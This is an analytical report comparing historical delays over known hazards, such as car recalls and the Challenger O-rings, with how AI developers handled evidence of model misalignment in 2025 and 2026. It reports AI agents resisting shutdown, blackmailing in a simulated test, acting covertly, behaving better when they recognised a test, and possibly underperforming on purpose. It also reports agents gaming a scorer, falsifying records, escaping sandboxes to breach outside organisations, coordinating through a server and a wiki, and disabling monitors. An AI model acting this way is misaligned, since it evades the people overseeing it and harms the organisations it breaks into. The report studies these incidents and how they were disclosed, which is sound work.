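A fairer sample would start from defects instead of disasters. Car recalls come close to such a sample, because carmakers must report safety recalls to the American regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), whether or not anybody has died. Each report must include a chronology of the main events that led to the decision to recall.

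For *The Recall Decision Exposed*, Astvansh, Ball and Josefy (2022) extracted these chronologies for 2,120 recalls by 27 manufacturers between 2009 and 2018. Twelve research assistants spent four months going through 82,785 files. The researchers counted the days from the first event in each chronology, when the company became aware of the defect, to the recall.

Average recall times ranged from 124 days at Jaguar to 733 at Suzuki. Individual recalls at General Motors took from 5 to 2,581 days, or about seven years. The four organisations in this report took between about 4 and 45 years, so they look like extreme cases of a common delay.

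Carmakers also took longer to issue a recall when more vehicles were affected and when NHTSA had forced the recall. A big recall costs more, which gives a company a reason to stall, but a defect in many models may also take longer to investigate. Astvansh and colleagues suspect that some forced recalls happened because the company had "dragged its feet".

The companies supplied the starting dates. The researchers checked these against more than 1.6 million customer complaints and found only 21 recalls, 1 per cent of the total, with a related complaint from before the stated date. This suggests that companies rarely overlooked earlier customer complaints, but the check could not reveal an internal test or a worried engineer's memo that a company had left out. The sample also excludes defects that companies never recalled.

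Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Hiding in the Herd*, examined whether carmakers wait for one another before announcing recalls. They analysed 3,117 recalls from 1966 to 2013 with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. They estimated that 73 per cent of recalls occurred in clusters. A cluster typically began after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days and included 7.6 recalls after the first.

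The stock market penalty was up to 67 per cent larger for the first recall in a cluster than for one that followed, so a company that went second could avoid up to 40 per cent of the penalty for going first (0.67 ÷ 1.67). The advantage of following shrank as time passed after the first recall. The penalty for going first was also larger when more time had passed since the last cluster.

Each company therefore has a reason to keep quiet about a defect until a rival discloses one, and then to disclose its own quickly. If they all reason this way, they stay silent longer and the first disclosure becomes more expensive. The tobacco companies needed an agreement to keep one another quiet, but carmakers may get some of the same result without one. *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* (Roddel, 2021) reports that the researchers offer clustering as one possible reason for the delays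 over Toyota's unintended acceleration, which they associate with 37 deaths, and General Motors' ignition switches, which they associate with 124.

The share prices show that waiting can pay, but not that companies wait on purpose, and Roddel leaves open whether they do it "consciously or unconsciously". Recalls averaged one every five or six days over the 48 years, so some would fall close together by chance, though the model is supposed to allow for that. Shared parts could also produce clusters. Astvansh and colleagues linked 47 per cent of their recalls to a supplier, and two carmakers that bought the same faulty part might well recall it in the same month without either timing its recall to follow the other's.

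*Hiding in the Herd* also relied on the dates when companies announced recalls, not the dates when they learned of the defects. Ball has urged NHTSA to publish the discovery dates in searchable form, according to the Kelley School of Business, where he teaches. Researchers could then check whether companies that already knew about a defect became more likely to announce a recall in the days after a rival did.

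## How evidence of AI misalignment differs from evidence of a physical hazard

A carmaker that suspects an ignition switch is faulty can take it apart and measure it. Misalignment is harder to confirm, because it is partly about why a model does what it does. A frontier lab has to infer this from the model's behaviour in tests, its written reasoning, logs of real incidents and measurements of its internal states. All of this evidence can have innocent explanations, and some of those explanations have turned out to be right.

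### What each kind of evidence can show

Tests show what a model does in a given situation. In more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* found that several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. A survival drive could explain this, but so could confusion about which instruction mattered more. Google DeepMind researchers tested the second explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* When they told Gemini 2.5 Pro explicitly that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, the resistance disappeared. That counts against a survival drive, but a model could still disable its off switch if an operator forgot to add the instruction.

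A model that misbehaves in a test may also be role-playing. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave models a fictional user's emails, which revealed that he was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, explained in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that his team had removed the harmless options one by one. When a model tried to email the chief executive, for instance, they added that he was on a plane. Lynch pointed out that the model could still have accepted being replaced.

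*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares such a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. For tests with conflicting instructions, the paper suggests a control that repeats the conflict with a harmless subject, such as which of two desserts to recommend. If the model wavers just as much, its behavior in the original test seemed threatening only because of the scenario.

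The test itself may also be unreliable. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, took one set of AI-generated answers and had other AI models grade them for misalignment. Between 3.7 and 12.9 per cent of the answers counted as misaligned, depending on the grader and the cut-off.

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can reveal a plan that its actions alone would not. In one simulated trading test, a model wrote that it could not admit to using insider information, then gave its manager a false account. But such text may not describe how the model reached its answer, so reading it like a tobacco company's memo could be a mistake. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which researchers gave models a hint that often changed their answers. The models mentioned the hint in their reasoning only 20 to 30 per cent of the time.

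Logs of real incidents show that a behaviour happens outside an artificial scenario and what damage it does, but they are weaker evidence of motive. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes claimed in tests to have finished work it had not done. In a log, such a claim would look much the same whether the model was covering up a failure or was mistaken about its results.

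Measuring a model's internal states might reveal deception that doesn't show in its text. The usual tool is a probe, a simple program trained to distinguish honest from deceptive answers using the model's internal activity. Gupta and colleagues tested two published probes on honest material, including sarcasm, a model speaking as a medieval peasant, and a translation of somebody else's lie. The probes often classified it as deceptive, probably because they had learned in part to recognize text that sounds deceptive.

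An experiment that changes the model's internal activity can show more, and is much closer to taking the switch apart. Gupta and colleagues describe one in which researchers found an internal pattern linked to refusals and removed it. The model stopped refusing harmful requests, while its general abilities barely changed.

### From 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent

Apollo Research, a British non-profit, tests models for *scheming*, which means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim. In 2025 it worked with OpenAI to see whether training could reduce scheming in two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. The researchers counted "covert actions", which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task.

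They gave the models written rules, the first of which banned covert actions and strategic deception, and trained them to reason about the rules before acting. They then ran 26 evaluations in more than 180 environments. Different researchers had built these tests independently of the training material, so the models could not pass just by repeating what they had practised.

After training, covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini. The reassuring interpretation is that training made the models about thirty times less likely to deceive, even in unfamiliar situations, and that they cited the rules as their reason for not deceiving.

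But the models often wrote that they were probably in a test, and they did so more after the training. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, can change its behaviour. To measure this effect, the researchers edited the models' reasoning. Covert actions increased when they removed remarks about testing and decreased when they inserted them. One worrying interpretation is that the training had partly taught the models to behave well in tests.

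How much of the improvement could evaluation awareness explain? Suppose that the trained o3 recognised a share *a* of the tests and never acted covertly in those. All its covert actions must then have come from the other tests, where the rate would be

0.4 per cent ÷ (1 − *a*)

| Share of tests that o3 recognised | Rate of covert actions in the rest |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 0.8 per cent |
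| 80 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 4 per cent |
| 97 per cent | about 13 per cent, as before training |

Awareness could therefore explain the whole fall only if o3 recognised nearly every test, which seems unlikely across so many environments. But if it recognised 80 or 90 per cent, the training cut covert actions by a factor of three to seven instead of thirty. Nobody can tell which row is correct, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

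OpenAI also tried the training on conversations resembling its real traffic, in which ChatGPT might, for example, claim to have fixed a user's code when it hadn't. Deception fell by a little more than half, from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent. OpenAI warns against comparing this result directly with the others, because the method was different, and says it does not fully understand why the fall was smaller. One possible reason is that realistic conversations gave the models fewer signs that they were being tested.

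There were other reasons for caution. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, the trained models sometimes quoted the rules correctly but still acted covertly. The researchers also gave one model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical GPT-5. The training suppressed the goal, but hostile prompts brought it back.

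The training probably reduced deception, but these tests cannot establish by how much. A lab that wanted to release the model could cite the thirtyfold fall, a critic could cite the evaluation awareness, and both would be reporting the data accurately. OpenAI acknowledged that a model that has stopped scheming looks the same from outside as one that has learned to hide it.

### The evidence from 2026

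A year later OpenAI had a model whose reasoning was harder to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, called Astra better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But OpenAI found that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. The model's system card calls this a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

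The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and on what share of the misbehaviour a monitor catches:

flags = misbehaviour × share caught

The number of flags would halve if Astra misbehaved half as often, or if the monitors caught half as large a share of its misbehavior. OpenAI has evidence that Astra misbehaves less often, since its other alignment tests also found Astra better at staying within its authority. Most of the evidence that Astra could evade monitors came from tests in which OpenAI had told it to try, so it shows that Astra can evade them more than that it is inclined to. Still, Transformer reports that the system card says of deliberate underperformance that "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was "very worried" that Astra was already doing this on safety tasks it disliked. OpenAI can't tell from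 the flags alone whether he is right unless it can estimate how much its monitors miss.

There is also evidence that hidden aims may be the wrong thing to fear most. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks at least 30 times each and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, as when it keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the scattered part. A model that competently pursued a wrong aim should show mostly bias. In tests on science, coding and safety questions, variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned or acted. In one family of models, the larger ones were more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest. The paper predicts that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but is less likely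 to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

That prediction goes well beyond what the tests showed. Exam questions give a model little opportunity to pursue a hidden aim, and the models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, are no longer the most capable. Hägele and colleagues themselves warn that consistent errors could dominate if developers train a model towards a badly chosen objective. In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) objects that measuring consistency against known answers cannot reveal whether a model drifts steadily away from reality in open-ended work. She founded a company that sells a way to detect such drift, but her point about the measurement is sound.

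If the prediction is right, it gives a lab another reason to dismiss a bad result, because a failure that disappears on the next run looks like a glitch. O-ring erosion was also erratic, and it was dangerous even though O-rings have no aims.

### Five differences from the historical evidence

| | The four cases | AI misalignment | Effect on inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurability | People could count heart attacks and measure burnt rubber | Results depend on definitions and on the grader | More likely |
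| Repeatability | Trials took months or years, and every shuttle flight risked a crew | A lab can run thousands of cheap tests, though small changes in wording matter | Less likely |
| Visible victims | Many, but often only after years | None in a simulated test | More likely |
| Outsiders' ability to check | Good for smoking and disease, very poor for the shuttle | Fairly good for released models, poor for unreleased ones | Less likely after release, more likely before |
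| Response to testing | The hazard itself did not respond | A model may behave better when it recognises a test | More likely |

Merck and its critics argued about what caused the heart attacks in the VIGOR trial, but they agreed on roughly how many there were. With misalignment, people can disagree about whether the same transcript shows any deception at all, which makes it easier for a lab to reframe the evidence.

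AI labs can repeat a test many times, so they should have less excuse for saying they have too little data. If a model acts covertly in 0.4 per cent of runs, about 750 runs give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it do so at least once. Analysts of Vioxx had to wait years for enough heart attacks to assess the risk, and NASA had flown only 24 shuttle missions before *Challenger*'s last launch. But a lab can also keep rewording a test until it gets a result it likes.

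The lack of victims matters because deaths in the earlier cases brought in outsiders. The MAX stayed in service until a second crash, despite years of internal evidence and an official forecast of more crashes. When a model blackmails a fictional executive, there are no bereaved families and no accident investigators demanding the files, so the lab can settle the matter privately.

Outsiders can test a rival's released AI models, an advantage Airbus did not have with Boeing's MCAS. Apollo's study with OpenAI also found covert actions in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. But Apollo needed OpenAI's permission to read the hidden reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, and that access was rate-limited and ended with the project.

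The most important of the five differences is that a model can behave differently when it recognises a test, which can cancel the advantage of being able to repeat tests many times. A thousand clean runs are weak evidence about real use if the model recognised most of them as tests. The nearest historical parallel is low-tar cigarettes, whose smokers took in more tar than the label suggested, although in that case it was the smokers who changed their behaviour. With AI, a lab can also train away the behaviour a test detects without knowing whether it has removed the cause. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that models might be improving at spotting tests faster than researchers were improving at testing.

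### The cost of false alarms

An employee who doubts an alarming result may simply be a good scientist. Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers were thrilled when the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace went through recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. After he published, the field lost its funding. Summerfield and colleagues worry that AI safety researchers, many of whom already expect dangerous AI, could make similar mistakes.

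Even a fairly good test can produce mostly false alarms if the danger is rare. Suppose that 10 models in 1,000 have a dangerous hidden aim, and that a test flags 90 per cent of those but also 10 per cent of the harmless ones. It will flag 9 dangerous models and 99 harmless ones, so the chance that a flagged model is dangerous is

9 ÷ (9 + 99) ≈ 8 per cent

Someone who dismissed every alarm would be right eleven times out of twelve.

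Each false alarm takes up researchers' time, makes the next warning easier to ignore, and may hold back a useful product. Apollo Research once advised a developer not to deploy a model and later said it was still uncertain whether the advice had been "overly cautious". In 2024 it had warned that evaluations were not yet good enough to hold up in court if a decision not to deploy were challenged, according to Transformer's article on scheming tests.

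But an 8 per cent chance of a dangerous hidden aim is far too high to ignore. Gupta and colleagues accept that calls for more evidence helped delay tobacco regulation, and they don't want labs to wait for proof before acting. They think bad behaviour in a test can justify monitoring, further investigation and disclosure. Evidence that the behaviour causes harm in realistic use strengthens the case for restricting the model. To claim that the model intends to deceive, researchers would need experiments that rule out the other explanations.

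This also suggests judging scepticism inside a lab by whether the sceptics test their own explanations. Google DeepMind's researchers had an obvious interest in an innocent explanation for Gemini's behaviour, but they drew a prediction from it and tested that prediction with a change of wording that others could try. Merck could have done the same with its naproxen explanation.

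## How AI developers handled evidence of danger in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 most evidence of misalignment came from tests. Developers published some of the most awkward results themselves, including Anthropic's blackmail experiment and OpenAI's study of covert actions. Publishing carried fairly little risk because the tests had hurt nobody. In 2026 AI agents (models that use tools such as web browsers to carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the computers of real organisations, so developers had victims to notify and more to lose by admitting what had happened.

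### Three warnings before the attack

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack that includes several facts embarrassing to OpenAI itself.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of the agents' usual safeguards to measure their maximum capability. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, to contain them. But the agents could all fetch software from one internal server. From May, agents in training and testing used this server to leave each other messages, and some found ways to reach the internet through it.

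| Date (2026) | What OpenAI's staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | Did not raise the alarm |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to agents in an ExploitGym run | Let the run continue |
| 5 July | Agents in control of the server as administrators | Took it offline, closed the known holes and resumed the tests on 7 July |

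According to OpenAI's log, agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, about a day after the tests resumed, and were inside Hugging Face's systems three days later.

On 27 June the staff correctly attributed what they saw to a hacking test. Hacking is expected in such a test, so the activity looked normal, even though the agents were supposed to attack practice targets, not OpenAI's own network. Barkett and colleagues advise labs to investigate odd behaviour as a signal in its own right instead of classifying it as a known risk.

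OpenAI responded quickly on 5 July, but it treated the incident as a software fault. It closed the holes the agents had used, then ran the same kind of test with models that were good at finding holes. NASA's Lawrence Mulloy did much the same in 1985, when he addressed only the suspected cause of one failed O-ring.

Structural secrecy also contributed. One team saw the message board in May and responders saw it in June, but OpenAI says that in early July its significance was not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

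Security staff see many harmless alerts, so the decision of 27 June might have looked reasonable to most of them at the time. The restart on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over a server.

### Nine days to notice and one to tell

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had gone to the police, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

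On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity in its systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents had taken control of part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

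OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to discover its role, less than another day to tell the victim, and one day to tell the public. By comparison, Boeing kept quiet about its broken alert for more than 14 months.

But this was a poor test of OpenAI's candour, because OpenAI could not have expected to keep its part secret for long. Hugging Face had already published, the police had a complaint, and Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's server. The events of late May are a better test because only OpenAI knew about them. It disclosed them in August, first at a security conference and then in the technical report.

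### How OpenAI explained the attack

OpenAI first said that the models had acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", Fortune (2026) reported in July. A Hugging Face employee who had helped reconstruct the attack agreed that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Fortune took this to mean that the AI had not known it was hacking.

Later evidence supports OpenAI's account of the agents' goal but not Fortune's account of their awareness. OpenAI had invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, although agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some also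 worked on falsifying records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsified passages.

METR also disagreed with OpenAI about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said they were looking for answers to the test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get their cheating past it. The agents had found a general way to cheat within hours, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had got the answer. OpenAI had not built that check, and without this mistake the agents might never have attacked Hugging Face.

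In its August report, OpenAI called the conduct misaligned, a much franker word than Merck or the tobacco companies used about their products. It also called the attack an "outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents.

The evidence on impossible tasks is strong. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The chance that a task came up there was therefore much higher if nobody had solved it:

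(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47 times as high

The attack was more of an "outlier" in its severity than in the behaviour behind it. OpenAI admits that in large training runs it is hard to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended. The first agent to try to break out in May was only filling in a spreadsheet and needed files it could not reach. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for forcing their way around obstacles, and that they did so more often as one training run went on. A lab that keeps making models more persistent and gives them some impossible tasks should expect more of this behaviour.

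This is partly reframing. But OpenAI published the facts a reader needs to dispute its label, whereas Merck ordered its salespeople not to mention the trial.

OpenAI also changed its description of the main model. On 21 July it described a pre-release model "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August it described a research prototype, comparable in scale to Sol and not intended for release. Both descriptions may be accurate, but the second makes the attack seem less connected to anything OpenAI sells. Sol, which was already on sale, also took part in the attack, with reduced safeguards. The blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues sensibly that companies should revise their accounts as they learn more, as long as they date and explain the corrections.

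OpenAI also reported that the safeguards in its commercial products, meaning the software and instructions it gives customers' agents, cut such break-ins more than a hundredfold in preliminary experiments. A hundredfold cut would have left about seven of the 700 attackers. This estimate is rough, because many of the 700 joined an attack that others had begun, and with so few agents it might never have started.

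OpenAI added that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That would have helped only if the team had then stopped the test, which the staff on call on 27 June did not do. OpenAI seems to have recognised this. Under its new procedure, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

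### What the outside investigators could examine

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. This arrangement was more independent than the one at Merck, whose directors paid John Martin's team $21 million to examine the company.

OpenAI still decided what METR could look at. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of METR's transcripts came from 7 July onwards. The investigation excluded the earlier incidents in training, the takeover of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response and planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from in the places METR had marked. METR also admitted that it did not want to scare other companies away from inviting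 investigators, and that this influenced some of its judgement calls in drafting.

These limits only slightly weaken METR's account of the agents, which rests on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They matter more for judging OpenAI's managers, because METR did not examine why staff let the run continue in June or restarted the tests in July. The public relies on OpenAI's account of those decisions.

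According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a fuller inquiry should examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would reliably remove the cause. METR thinks that could take weeks or months.

### What outsiders found first

The case that comes closest to suppression involves DseWiki, a German wiki that Fortune (2026) reported on in September. Outside researchers found that AI agents had been using its pages to communicate, and that when moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. The agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors using OpenAI web addresses viewed the site. The researchers inferred that OpenAI employees had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. OpenAI apparently told nobody, and according to Fortune, the episode revived questions about how the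 company had handled the Hugging Face breach.

If the researchers are right, someone at OpenAI knew in time to act, and the company said nothing until others published. But an engineer can stop a misbehaving run without telling anyone responsible for notifying outsiders, so the silence could have resulted from structural secrecy rather than a decision to hide something. The visits to the site aren't enough to determine which.

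Ten days after Fortune's article, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of data for further cases. The search cost more than $500,000 a day in computing, according to El Urbano de San Carlos' *OpenAI notificó a más 100 organizaciones por fallas en sus agentes*.

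The tobacco companies reportedly agreed not to do research that might incriminate them. OpenAI, by contrast, spent heavily to search its own records, and almost every case it found gave it another organisation to notify. But it did so only after the Hugging Face attack had shown that there was something to find.

One notice, about agents' access to public health systems, went to Australia, where the authorities reportedly did not find it very alarming. El Urbano de San Carlos also reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had shared confidential information with outside organisations. The dismissals would matter a great deal if the researchers had been trying to warn people about a hazard that OpenAI was hiding. A single news item is not enough to establish this, and companies also dismiss people for ordinary leaks.

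The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, did its own investigation and found unapproved edits that it attributed to OpenAI's agents, most of them in test areas that few readers see. It also found failed attempts to compromise a note-taking tool. Heavy automated use may also have contributed to an outage in May. Engadget's *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* quotes the foundation's technology chief, Selena Deckelmann, who complained about the effort it took to work out whose agents were responsible and warned against letting such conduct become the "new normal".

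### How the delays compare

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Axios reported that Meta also said, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

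| Episode (2026) | From event to discovery | From discovery to disclosure | First to disclose | Developer's explanation | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internet access in May | About a day | Up to 3 months | OpenAI | Blocked tasks, unintended use of a shared server | Nothing at the time |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, July | 9 days | Same day to the victim, 1 day to the public | Hugging Face | "Outlier scenario" | The test on 20 July, the main model on 25 July |
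| OpenAI: German wiki | Unclear | None before outsiders published | Outside researchers | None known | The agents' use of the wiki |
| Anthropic: three breaches | 3 to 4 months for the earliest, including disclosure | See left | Anthropic | Misconfigured tests | Some tests and training, for several weeks |
| OpenAI: internet access in September | About a day | About 5 days | OpenAI | Configuration error | Training of the most capable models, for 11 days |

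These delays run from days to months, while the four historical organisations took between about 4 and 45 years to act decisively. Some of the difference comes from the technology, because computers log agents' actions minute by minute. The sample is also biased in the developers' favour, because the table includes only disclosed incidents.

Measuring delay only from discovery also creates a bad incentive, because a company that hardly looks for incidents will discover few and can report those promptly. For Hugging Face, most of the delay was the nine days before discovery, and OpenAI could have shortened the delay most by acting on the warnings of May and June.

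### When a misconfigured test is a real explanation

Anthropic blamed misconfigured tests for its three breaches. OpenAI blamed a configuration error in September. Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied".

Suppose a tester tells an agent to break into a practice computer but accidentally gives it the address of a real one. The agent attacks the real computer because a person told it to, and correcting the address solves the problem. The tester was careless and may have broken the law, but the attack is not evidence that the model pursues its own aims.

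Some of Anthropic's breaches may have been like this. In one, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. Whether that counts as misalignment depends on what the model had reason to believe. If its instructions described the whole internet as a simulation, the test was at fault. If it saw signs that the systems were real and carried on, the faulty set-up explains why it could continue, but not why it did.

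OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents behind the July attack, but they got around one control after another. Some of those controls were weak, but a configuration error doesn't explain the attack. METR's transcripts show agents joining an attack that they recognised as out of bounds. OpenAI had also corrected the known weaknesses on 5 and 6 July, and agents were back on the internet two days later.

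In the September case, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) calls this an escape attempt. The error explains how the attempt succeeded but not why the model made it.

A developer can test whether the set-up caused a model's attempts to escape its sandbox by correcting the set-up, running the same model again and counting failed attempts as well as successful ones. If the attempts stop, the set-up was the cause. If they continue but fail, the sandbox is more secure but the model is still misaligned.

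Calling a test "misconfigured" reflects badly on the company that ran it, which makes the explanation more believable. But it may still be the least damaging admission the company could make, because engineers can repair a careless test set-up in a week, while a dangerous disposition in the model may threaten the product.

### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI departed from the historical pattern of carrying on, and stopped twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training and a delay to the company's largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI also held back GPT-6 Astra until 3 September.

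The second pause began around 20 September, after the model's escape attempt, and covered OpenAI's most capable models. The company had teams of agents try to break out of its improved sandboxes. The agents used previously unknown flaws to reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

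NASA grounded the shuttle for more than two and a half years. Engineers can repair a computer network much faster than a rocket booster, so 11 days is not absurdly short, but whether it was long enough depends on what the repairs achieved. OpenAI wrote that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a route that takes more effort. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by 22 October.

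In late September OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

OpenAI's decision to give up the release is the best evidence against the historical pattern, because the model had no known victims and outsiders could not run the tests. Boeing had a similar chance in 2012, when its own simulator session went badly, but did not take it. However, OpenAI decided two months after a scandal, while regulators were watching and GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so the release may have been unusually easy to give up.

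OpenAI also disclosed a mistake that few outsiders could have discovered. On 7 May, before the attack, it announced that some training runs had accidentally based rewards partly on models' written reasoning, against its own policy, according to *AI News*. This can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the model harder to monitor. OpenAI said it had found no clear sign of that, and it asked METR, Redwood and Apollo Research to review its analysis.

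Anthropic also halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

These pauses were real, and at least one planned product did not appear on time. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* therefore goes too far when it says that AI companies call for slower development but "never seem to follow through themselves". However, the developers chose when to stop, what to stop and when they had done enough, and most of the pauses lasted weeks or less.

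### After training resumed

Disclosures continued through the autumn. In October, *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* (Rao, 2026) reported that agents had interfered with one of the safeguards meant to detect their misbehavior.

On 18 November OpenAI described an agent that had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text, but said it was uncertain. It published the case within a few weeks, although no email had leaked and outsiders were unlikely to find out. NASA's booster managers had stopped classing O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so a similarly harmless case would no longer have been reported widely even inside NASA.

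State and federal officials are also investigating. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states asked it to preserve internal documents. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. California has since sued OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control" and that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

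Those are allegations, and the count of 80 may include trivial break-ins as well as serious ones. But the lawsuit could reveal internal messages from May to July, including anything the on-call staff wrote on 27 June when they decided the test could continue.

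## Which patterns would probably recur under competition

While OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, its rivals could continue. A pause that short does a company little harm. A developer with strong evidence of misalignment might need to pause for many months, and would have to decide to do so knowing that a competitor could release a similar model in the meantime.

### How a race lowers safety

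Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) present a simple mathematical model of this choice in *Racing to the Precipice*. In it, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

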